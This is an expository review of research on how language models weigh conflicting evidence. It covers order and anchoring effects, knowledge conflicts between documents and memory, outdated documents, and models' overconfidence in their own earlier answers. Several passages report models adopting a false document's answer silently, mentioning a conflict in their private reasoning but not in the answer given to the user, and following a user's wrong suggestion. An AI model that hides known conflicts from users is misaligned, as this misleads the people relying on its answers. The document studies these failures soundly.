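A forced choice can exaggerate an order effect. If two equally accurate tests of the household's well disagree, the probability of excess lead returns to 0.50. If a model has to answer "yes" or "no" and always goes with the first test, its answers will show complete primacy even though the probability it assigns may be exactly right. Much the same problem arises when Fitch's model has to pick one of two words and the labels favor neither.

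*Fragile Preferences* (2025) studies models that compare options, and separates this kind of tie-breaking, where a model harmlessly picks the first of two equally good options, from real distortion, where a model picks a worse option because of its position. Models favoured earlier options when the options were good and later ones when they were poor. Choosing between options differs from updating on evidence, but the finding shows that the same model can favour either end of a list.

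### Asking after each item or only at the end

Order effects in people depend partly on when psychologists ask for a judgement. In Hogarth and Einhorn's account, people tend towards recency when they give a judgement after every item, and towards primacy when they answer only at the end of a short, simple series.

Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (2026), looked for a similar pattern in language models. Many of the models instead had positional biases opposite to those of people, and the biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. A theory of human order effects therefore predicts model behavior poorly, and better general ability has not removed the problem.

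Timing might affect models in a way it does not affect people, because a model's earlier answers may remain in the context. Lei and Cooper found that when a model predicted many points in a single reply, its later predictions followed its earlier ones. The resulting curves were smoother than when the model predicted each point separately, but fitted the original observations less well.

### Three capitals in one document

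In longer texts, a model has to find the conflicting evidence before it can weigh it. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) inserted three incompatible statements into Wikipedia articles of about 5,000 words. In one set, each statement names a different city (Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith) as the capital of an invented country called Xaltruvia. Nothing in the article supports one over the others, so a careful reader would give each a probability of one third and mention the conflict. Kurfalı and Östling varied the order of the statements, where they appeared in the article and how often each appeared, and compared the probabilities that eight open models gave to the three names.

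Repetition had a large effect on every model. Stating a name five times instead of once multiplied the odds that a model would choose it by 2.3 for Llama-3.3-70B and by 63 for Llama-3.1-8B. Other things being equal, that would raise a probability of one third to 0.54 for the first model and 0.97 for the second. A statement repeated within one document is still a single report, so it doesn't deserve the extra weight that five independent reports would.

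The effect of order depended on the model and on where the statements appeared. The table shows the odds of choosing the last of the three statements relative to the first, when each appears once. Values above 1 mean the last statement was favored (recency), and values below 1 mean the first was (primacy). The figures for statements at the end of the article are the basic position effect multiplied by Kurfalı and Östling's estimate of how much that layout changes it.

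| Model | Statements side by side at the start | Statements spaced out near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.2 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.5 | 41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.12 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 14 |

All eight models leaned towards the last statement when the statements were spaced out near the end of the article. That statement was also the closest to the question, which came directly after the article. But closeness does not fully explain the results, because Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B leaned towards the first statement when all three stood side by side at the end.

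Kurfalı and Östling also had the models write out their answers, and added two small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. Across all ten models, 83% of the answers gave one name and did not mention the others. But in a trial with 50 documents, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently identified the contradiction and usually did not choose a name. The open models' written answers often differed from the name they had given the highest probability.

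Failure to find the conflicting statements does not fully explain why models don't mention the conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models almost always gave a single answer even in texts of about 1,000 words, which are short enough to search easily. In texts of about 25,000 words, some models more often gave neither of the two answers in the text, which looks like a failure to find them. The prompt asked for only a name. Without that instruction, models mentioned the conflict more often but still missed or ignored a large majority of the conflicts.

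### When the beginning of a long text fades

A test with one relevant passage and no contradiction isolates how well a model finds information. Models often use facts at the start or end of a text better than facts in the middle, an effect called *lost in the middle*. Some studies find this effect and others don't. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) attribute the disagreement to how much of the *context window* the input fills. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

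Researchers placed a short passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text, and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of each model's context window. The lost-in-the-middle effect, in which models use facts in the middle less well than facts at the start or end, was strongest when the text filled no more than half of the window. In longer texts, the advantage of facts at the end remained fairly stable, but the advantage of facts at the start faded until models used them no better than facts in the middle, and sometimes worse.

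Veseli and colleagues also tested whether a fact's position affects reasoning itself. One passage states that John's kitchen has a marble floor and that Ethan is in John's kitchen. Answering whether the kitchen has a marble floor requires only finding the fact, while answering whether Ethan is in a room with a marble floor requires combining two facts. When a model found the relevant fact, where that fact appeared made little difference to the reasoning.

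If the same holds for conflicting evidence, some apparent over-updating in long conversations comes from failing to retrieve earlier evidence. Suppose the laboratory's report is at the start of a nearly full context window and the kit's result is at the end. A chatbot that retrieves only the kit's result will answer 0.25, and so will one that retrieves both results and updates on the kit with a slope of 3. An experimenter can distinguish the two by asking the chatbot what the laboratory reported. If it can't answer, the problem is in retrieving the evidence.

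### The first search result

AI agents that search for information choose which evidence to read as well as how to weigh it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on small collections of documents about invented people and events. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents support the right answer (Ines Ashdown), two support a wrong one (Maren Morrow), and 15 are irrelevant.

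The first page of search results contained one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu changed only which candidate's document came first. An agent could take three actions, each either searching or opening a document. In a comparison without searching, the model received all five relevant documents in full, with one or the other candidate's document first. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model gave the wrong answer when the wrong candidate's document came first, and how often it declined to choose when it could search.

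| Model | Effect during search | Effect with all documents supplied | Declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

Nine models showed a detectable effect during search, ranging from 7.6 to 66 points. The tenth, Fable 5, had too many missing responses for Xiao and Yu to be sure of the direction of its effect. When the models were given all the documents, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect. GLM-5's small effect during search is only limited reassurance, because the model chose an answer in only about one trial in nine.

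The evidence also differs between the two conditions, as Xiao and Yu acknowledge. If every document is equally reliable, a model with all five has a three-to-two majority for the right answer. An agent that opens the two relevant documents on the first page has a tie, with one document for each candidate. With a likelihood ratio of 3 per document, the five documents give the right candidate a probability of 0.75 and the two documents give 0.50. Part of the effect during search may therefore be tie-breaking. A fairer comparison would give a model the same two documents without searching.

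Records of which documents the agents opened show that the two models failed for different reasons. Opus 5's errors came from stopping too early. In the 200 trials where the wrong candidate's document came first, it opened the right candidate's document in only 58. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but it did in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right candidate's document in 193 of its 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. It usually went with the document that came first instead of saying that the two conflicted.

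### Planting a hypothesis

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer, say they were unsure of it and ask the agent to check. This lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four other models lost between 15 and 34 points, while Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

For the two GPT models, most of the harm from the wrong suggestion occurred during the search. The share of trials where Luna's searches returned any document against the suggested answer fell by 55.5 percentage points. Luna often put the suggested name in its queries, and the keyword search then returned documents containing that name. In the 66 trials where Sol received the wrong suggestion but opened a document against it, Sol never followed the suggestion. MiniMax followed it in 45% of such trials, which could reflect trust in the user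 as well as a failure to weigh the document.

Reading more contrary evidence did not reliably make agents more accurate. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened hardly any more opposing documents. MiniMax opened more of them, and its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The number of opposing documents an agent reads is therefore a poor measure of how well it updates.

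### Numbers that should not matter

In Tversky and Kahneman's classic anchoring experiment, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 65 gave higher estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations than people who saw it stop at 10. For *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) ran similar tests on six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. A prompt contains the number on which the wheel stopped, then a question about whether the true percentage is larger or smaller, and then a request for a best guess.

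Valencia-Clavijo did not rely on a single written guess from each model. He calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, scaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and took their average:

$$\text{estimate} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} i\,p_i$$

This can detect an anchoring effect too weak to change the model's most likely answer. Higher anchors mostly produced higher estimates, although the size of the effect varied greatly between models. Some of the increase may be copying, since a number that has just appeared in the prompt can become a more likely next word without any change in the model's underlying estimate for the United Nations question.

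Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested two kinds of anchor on 11 models. One is a comparison value, as in asking how many fjords Norway has and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500. The other is an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. For comparison values, they measured the strength of the effect as

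$$\text{anchor index} = \left|\frac{\text{median answer}_{\text{high}} - \text{median answer}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. GPT-4o averaged 0.34, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 0.28. The next table gives the share of questions on which Huang and colleagues counted a model as anchored.

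| Model | Comparison value | Irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 33% | 5% |

The larger models were much better at ignoring the slot machine than the comparison value. Being influenced by the comparison value may be partly reasonable, because someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords has probably not chosen the number at random, and a reader who knows little about fjords could learn something from it. The slot machine's number offers no information about pelicans, so it is a cleaner test of over-updating. But its scoring is looser, because Huang and colleagues counted any large, statistically significant change as anchoring, even if the model's answer moved away from the number.

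### Confidence and resistance to anchors

Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that a model's confidence affects its resistance to an anchor more than its accuracy does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are right.

A reader who mistakes an anchor for weak evidence would show the same pattern. Suppose the reader's estimate has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the reader treats the anchor as a measurement with an error of $\tau$. If both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule moves the estimate by

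$$\text{shift} = (\text{anchor} - \text{estimate})\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

With an estimate of 30, an anchor of 65 and a $\tau$ of 40, an unsure reader with a $\sigma$ of 20 moves up by 7 points, while a confident reader with a $\sigma$ of 5 moves up by about half a point. These shifts are the same whether or not 30 is correct. If models behave this way, they adjust sensibly for their own uncertainty but are wrong to give the anchor any weight.

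Recording only written answers could also explain why a confident model seems more resistant to an anchor than an unsure one, even if the anchor moved both equally. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.99, a small push towards another answer will not change what it writes. If its two leading answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the same push in log odds can reverse their order. Measuring the whole distribution, as Valencia-Clavijo did, would help to separate these explanations.

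### Why some tests find primacy and others recency

The type of task partly explains why some models favour later evidence and others favour earlier evidence. In the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, models had to predict what came next in a sequence, and they relied mostly on the later tosses. Fitch's model was given two short documents, with no sequence to continue, and favoured the earlier one. The largest order effect that Igoe and colleagues found in their trained models was small and also favoured earlier evidence.

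Query timing alone cannot explain this difference. Li and colleagues asked for a prediction after all the tosses and found a recency bias, while Fitch asked after both documents and found a primacy bias. Timing may still change the direction or strength of a bias within a single task, which Cekinmez and colleagues tested.

The direction of the effect also varies between models. With three statements side by side at the start of the same articles, Qwen2.5-32B strongly favoured the last one over the first, while Gemma-2-9B strongly favoured the first over the last. Gemma-2-9B's preference reversed when the statements moved towards the end, so a fixed trait of the model cannot explain it. Part of a bias towards the beginning may come from the architecture that most language models share, as MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* describes, but that cannot explain why models respond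 differently to the same text. In Fitch's tests, changing only the wording changed the size of the effect about fivefold.

A single prompt template therefore can't establish that a model favours early or late evidence. Experimenters can reduce the problem by testing both orders and averaging the log odds. In Fitch's example, averaging the log odds of 0.79 and 0.69 gives a probability of 0.74. This removes the effect of position but leaves any error that is the same in both orders. For example, a model that moved half as far as it should on every piece of evidence would give the same answer in either order but would still under-update.

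## Knowledge-conflict studies: documents against what the model already knows

A chatbot can often answer a question from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. If a household asks for the legal limit on lead in drinking water and pastes in a leaflet, the leaflet may give a different figure from the one the chatbot learned. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Most study it by asking a model a question without any documents, then giving it a document that supports another answer and counting how often it switches.

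Knowledge-conflict studies differ on what the model should do when a document contradicts what it already knows. Some of them evaluate systems meant to report what a search has found, so they count switching to the document's answer as a success. Others plant false documents and count the same switch as a failure.

### Clinging to memory or following the document

Early research found that models often ignored the document. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the right answer in a passage with another name, so that the United States declared war in 1917 on Taiwan instead of Germany. They then asked T5, an early Google language model that they had trained to answer questions from passages, whom the United States fought in the First World War. Their measure was the *memorisation ratio*,

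$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model keeps the original answer and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio ignores answers that match neither.

The ratio was 29.5% for questions from T5's training set, but only 1.5% for new questions whose answers did not appear in that set. T5 therefore mostly kept answers it had recently been trained to give. It also ignored passages more often when its training passages came from a poor search system and frequently lacked the answer. This is sensible, since the passages in such training are unreliable.

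In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested models with two kinds of passage that contradicted the models' own answers. Some passages had only a name swapped, so that one called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument. Models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to keep their own answers after reading these. When ChatGPT instead wrote a whole new passage supporting the false answer, the models nearly always switched to it.

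A careful reader should also respond differently to these passages. The edited passage's mention of the Washington Monument is evidence that the passage is wrong, but the newly written passages could contain extra support for the false answer. For example, one that gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France cites an official government website.

Xie and colleagues also gave models several passages at once, some supporting the model's own answer and some contradicting it. The table shows how often each of three models kept its answer, as a percentage of the cases where it chose either that answer or the contrary one.

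| Model | Two against | One for, two against | One for, one against | Two for, one against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 | 30 | 43 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 50 | 65 | 91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 | 22 | 58 | 73 |

The third column does not establish a strong confirmation bias, which is how Xie and colleagues describe the models' preference for passages that agree with them. If the two passages are equally reliable, they cancel out, so a Bayesian reader that must choose should keep its original answer every time. ChatGPT kept its answer in only 43% of cases, which suggests that it gave its own knowledge too little weight or found the contrary passages more convincing.

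### What the right switching rate would be

To say whether a model switches too often, a researcher needs to know how reliable the document is compared with the model's own knowledge. Suppose the chatbot's unaided answers to questions like the one about lead are right 80% of the time, and leaflets like the household's are right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that either the chatbot's figure or the leaflet's must be correct.

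Before the chatbot reads the leaflet, the odds in favour of its own figure are 4:1. The leaflet is nine times more likely to give the figure it does if that figure is right than if the chatbot's figure is right, so the odds become 4:9. The probability that the leaflet's figure is right is now 9/13, or 0.69. The next table gives this probability for other levels of reliability.

| Reliability of the model's own answer | Document right 70% of the time | Document right 90% of the time | Document right 99% of the time |
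|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

If the chatbot has to give one answer, it should give the more probable one, so it should always switch when the table shows a probability above 0.50 and never switch otherwise. At a probability of 0.69, always switching is right 69% of the time, while switching at random in 69% of cases is right only 57% of the time.

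Switching is also a poor measure of the size of the update. In the leaflet example, the chatbot switches at any update slope above 0.63. The probability of its original figure falls to 0.46 at a slope of 0.7, to 0.31 at a slope of 1, and to less than 0.01 at a slope of 3.

*ClashEval* (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, provides a better comparison because it includes cases where only the document is right and cases where only the model's own answer is right. The table gives percentages.

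| Model | Follows the document when only the document is right | Follows the document when only its own answer is right | Keeps its own answer when only that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90 | 31 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88 | 40 | 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86 | 49 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 61 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 63 | 24 |

All five models followed correct documents more often than incorrect ones. They were also more likely to switch to the document's answer if they had given their unaided answer a low probability, and less likely if the document's answer was far from the truth. Both tendencies are in the direction Bayes' rule requires.

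### Three kinds of conflict

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier studies seemed to disagree because they had mixed up three situations. If a model sees only a document, its response depends mainly on how coherent the document is. If the model has already committed to an answer before it sees the document, its response depends mainly on how well it knows the fact. If the task specifies which source to use, that instruction matters most.

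Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions about subjects such as films and books. Each document was a single confident sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. He used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each subject appeared in the models' training data, and divided the questions into three equal groups by that estimate. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the false answer.

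| Model | Document alone, obscure facts | Document alone, famous facts | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, middle group | After answering, famous facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 88 | 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 86 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 97 | 96 | 97 | 95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 72 | 85 | 79 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 | 94 | 64 | 52 | 43 |

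Without documents, the models answered between 40% (DeepSeek) and 62% (GPT-5.5) of all the questions correctly. A model with such unreliable knowledge should usually defer to a source that is right 90% of the time, so the high rates for obscure facts may be reasonable. The rates for famous facts are harder to defend, because a model whose answer is 98% reliable should abandon it only for a more reliable document, and these documents were single sentences with no stated source.

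A model's earlier reply adds no evidence, so the model should follow the document equally often whether or not it has already answered. For famous facts, Claude followed the document 99% of the time when it hadn't yet answered, but 72% of the time when it had. A difference in the prompts may account for some of this drop. After the model had answered, the user introduced the false sentence by remarking that a new source disagreed, which draws attention to the conflict.

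In another version, the user told the model what it had previously said, but the conversation contained no earlier reply from the model. GPT-5.5 followed the document in 98% of these cases and Claude in 94%, about as often as when they were given only the document.

To test the effect of instructions, Jeripity Venkata gave the models 100 of the questions with the same false sentences. When he told them to use only the document, all five followed it every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document in 6% of cases, Claude in 8%, Gemini in 12%, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%. Gemini clearly could resist the document when instructed, although it had hardly done so after answering.

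A model can follow a document under such an instruction without changing its beliefs. Similarly, a person who is asked what legal limit is printed in a leaflet can answer correctly while being sure the leaflet is wrong.

### How much of the old disagreement this explains

Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between Longpre and colleagues' and Xie and colleagues' results to the coherence of the documents. He did not vary coherence himself, but Xie and colleagues did, on the same models, and their comparison supports him. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, provide further support from 31 models. When they replaced a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the false answer rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

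Coherence may not be the only cause, however. Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In one older model, Pythia 2.8B, this raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In newer model families, the same text often lowered the rate. Training also matters, since T5 rarely kept answers that were absent from its training set.

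In a single study, Xie and colleagues found that models readily accept one document that contradicts their answer, but resist when they also see a document that supports it. These results don't conflict, because a reader should be harder to persuade when it has more evidence for its view.

The account also covers a 2022 experiment by Hung-Ting Chen and colleagues, in which models given 50 to 100 passages almost never relied on their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata suggests that so many passages overwhelm that knowledge. Ordinary Bayesian updating predicts this without a separate category. If the passages are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 9, two of them have a combined ratio of 81, enough to outweigh an answer that is 98% reliable.

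The evidence on instructions is less favourable to the account. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer only from its own knowledge. It was right 89% of the time when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge, 72% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 34% when the contradiction was plausible. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. When they told the model to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its knowledge. Instructions therefore do not fully determine which source a model uses, and the perfect compliance in Jeripity Venkata's test may be because his documents were short and mostly believable.

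The effect of familiarity also varies. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models relied more on their own knowledge for frequently mentioned countries in 17 of 31 cases, but Qwen3-32B showed no such pattern. Rewording the question alone could change how often a model gave its memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points, so a switching rate from a single prompt cannot be treated as a stable property of a model.

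### When the document is out of date

Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that documents changed models' answers less for facts that vary over time or between viewpoints than for facts that never change. Yet a model should be especially willing to replace its memory of a fact that changes often. She also warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject documents, because the documents that real searches return rarely conflict with what the model remembers.

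Sometimes the model's knowledge is current and the document is outdated. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tests this case with medical recommendations that have since been reversed. It first asked 12 models about the recommendations without giving them any documents. The models did almost perfectly on reversals from years before their training, but worse on recent ones. GPT-4o answered 76% of the recent questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87%.

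The researchers then showed four open models an outdated document for each question that the model had answered correctly. When the document came with only a neutral heading and its year, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned its correct answer in 30% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 37%. Telling the models to follow the document over prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Under similar instructions, rates for the four models ranged from 17% to 91% across medicine, law, software and platform policy. In a smaller test, GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

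The rates with the instruction are weak evidence about updating, because the prompt required the model to follow the document over its own knowledge. The rates without it are more worrying, since an expired recommendation should carry no weight against the current one. But a model can know the current advice without knowing when it replaced the old advice, and may then have no reason to think the document has expired.

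The test on 50 recommendations with known end dates supports this explanation for large models. The table gives each model's applicability gap, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the date made no difference.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
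| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two larger models almost always handled superseded advice correctly once the prompt stated when that advice stopped applying. The smaller models often failed even with this information. In a separate test, models sometimes labelled a document as outdated but still followed it in their answers.

Search systems can help by ranking newer documents higher. When the dates were accurate, this reduced the rate at which models abandoned correct answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. However, wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top.

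### Asking a model to check the document

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested whether telling a model to verify a document works as a safeguard, using 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, another model wrote a true passage, a false passage and a passage without the answer. The baseline prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge, and give whichever answer they believed. The verification prompt asked models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also told them to base their decision mainly on it.

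The table gives results, in per cent, for events that took place before the models' training data ended.

| Model | Adopts false answer, baseline | Adopts false answer, verification | Correct with true passage, baseline | Correct with true passage, verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 34 | 87 | 86 | 64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43 | 75 | 92 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 87 | 77 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 87 | 83 | 65 |
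| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82 | 92 | 84 | 66 |

The verification prompt made every model worse with both true and false passages. With false passages, the models adopted more false answers, especially on questions they could answer correctly without a passage. With true passages, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini lost accuracy mostly because they declined to answer.

The instruction to favour the passage seems to be more harmful than the request to check it. Lai and Huang compared four prompts on 902 questions about later events. When they told o4-mini to favour the passage without checking it, its rate of false answers rose from 82% to 97%, compared with 96% under the verification prompt. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 91% to 97% when it was told to favour the passage, but fell to 79% under the verification prompt. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect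 of each instruction.

Models could answer at most 10% of questions about events after their training data ended unaided. A plausible news passage was usually the best evidence they had, so adopting its answer was not necessarily over-updating. The verification prompt reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of false answers about these events from 72% to 61%, but nearly all of the reduction came from Claude declining to answer. It also declined more often when the passage was true.

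Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told models to trust their own knowledge if the two conflicted. On the earlier events, this prompt restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the verification prompt. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point.

The models had therefore kept the relevant knowledge, and the prompt determined how much weight they gave it. Information about a source's reliability would justify changing that weight, but the verification prompt contained only a rule about which source to favour.

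### Switching with and without a warning

A chatbot that gives the leaflet's figure can also tell the household that it remembers a different one. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often models disclose such conflicts. They selected 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that each of five models could answer correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model wrote documents supporting a plausible wrong answer to each. The researchers also used questions from two existing benchmarks. They asked the models to choose an answer and briefly justify it.

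The models adopted the document's answer in most cases on Luo and colleagues' own questions and on one of the two existing benchmarks, but not on the other, whose claims were more obviously false. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict. Luo and colleagues call following the document without mentioning the conflict *silent adoption*, and following it while mentioning the conflict *flagged adoption*. Silent adoption was more common, while flagged adoption was most noticeable in Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B.

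Every model was much more likely to keep its own answer in responses that mentioned the conflict. This does not prove that detecting a conflict makes a model reject the document, because a model that rejects the document has to explain why, and that usually involves mentioning the conflict.

Luo and colleagues treat flagged adoption as a failure to resolve the conflict correctly. In their test the document was always wrong, but a model that cannot know this may have good reason to respond that way. In the leaflet example, the best answer is the leaflet's figure, with a warning that the chatbot's original figure has a 31% chance of being right. Silent adoption gives the household the same figure without the warning.

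Some models recognised more conflicts than they disclosed. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the justification meant for the user, while Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it more often in the justification.

Luo and colleagues also put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. Models mentioned a conflict almost every time the false claim was highly implausible, but only about a quarter of the time when it was most plausible. A plausible claim should shift a reader's beliefs more than an absurd one, but users are also less likely to notice when a plausible claim is wrong. Models also occasionally reported a conflict when the document was based on the right answer.

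## Experiments on a model's attachment to its own earlier answer

In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models generally followed a false document less often once they had answered, even though their answers added no evidence. His prompts also differed in other ways, so a cleaner test gives a model the same evidence with and without its earlier answer.

### Hiding a model's answer from itself

Experimenters can delete a model's earlier answer from its context, whereas psychologists can't make a participant forget one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They first asked it which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it advice supposedly from another language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance)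 to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, opposed it or was blank. The researchers either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Because they had invented the adviser, they could try every combination on each of 2,000 questions.

They measured confidence by token probabilities, which they rescaled to match how often Gemma was right. They then compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with that of an *ideal observer*, which applies Bayes' rule to the initial confidence $p$ and the adviser's accuracy $a$. After opposing advice, the correct confidence is

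$$p_{\text{final}} = \frac{(1-a)\,p}{(1-a)\,p + a\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other latitude. By Bayes' rule, Gemma's confidence should fall to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. That is still above 50%, so Gemma should keep its answer.

Averaged over all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its earlier answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. After opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When its earlier answer was visible, Gemma changed it only after opposing advice.

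Seeing its earlier answer also raised Gemma's confidence. When the advice was blank, final confidence was almost exactly right on average if the answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high if it was visible. A rise from 0.75 to 0.96, for example, multiplies the odds by eight, which is what agreement from an independent source with 89% accuracy would justify. Kumaran and colleagues call the effect of seeing the answer a *choice-supportive bias*, after a similar effect in people.

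Three further experiments narrowed down the cause:

- **Copying:** Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and in some trials the experimenters replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw.
- **Text against memory:** the bias also appeared with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. A general preference for text over parametric knowledge therefore can't explain it.
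- **Ownership:** when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

The last result is the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies, because another model's agreement is at least weak evidence, unlike a model's repetition of its own answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the same "ownership bias" in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made the model's confidence in it more accurate.

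### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues divided each observed change in confidence by the ideal observer's change, both in percentage points. With the answer hidden, the ratio was 1.095 for agreeing advice, close to the ideal of 1, but 2.58 for opposing advice. In the worked example, a ratio of 2.58 would lower confidence from 0.80 to 0.37, which is an update slope of about 2.3 in log odds.

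An ideal observer should abandon its answer only if its confidence in that answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time at any confidence below 0.77 when the adviser was right 50% of the time. The thresholds for advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy were 0.92 and 0.96. Switching on the 50% adviser's advice is the clearest error, because advice that is right half the time on a two-way question gives no information.

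The next table shows how often four models changed their minds after opposing advice, and the two ratios with the answer hidden.

| Model | Changed mind, answer hidden | Changed mind, answer visible | Ratio, opposing advice | Ratio, agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
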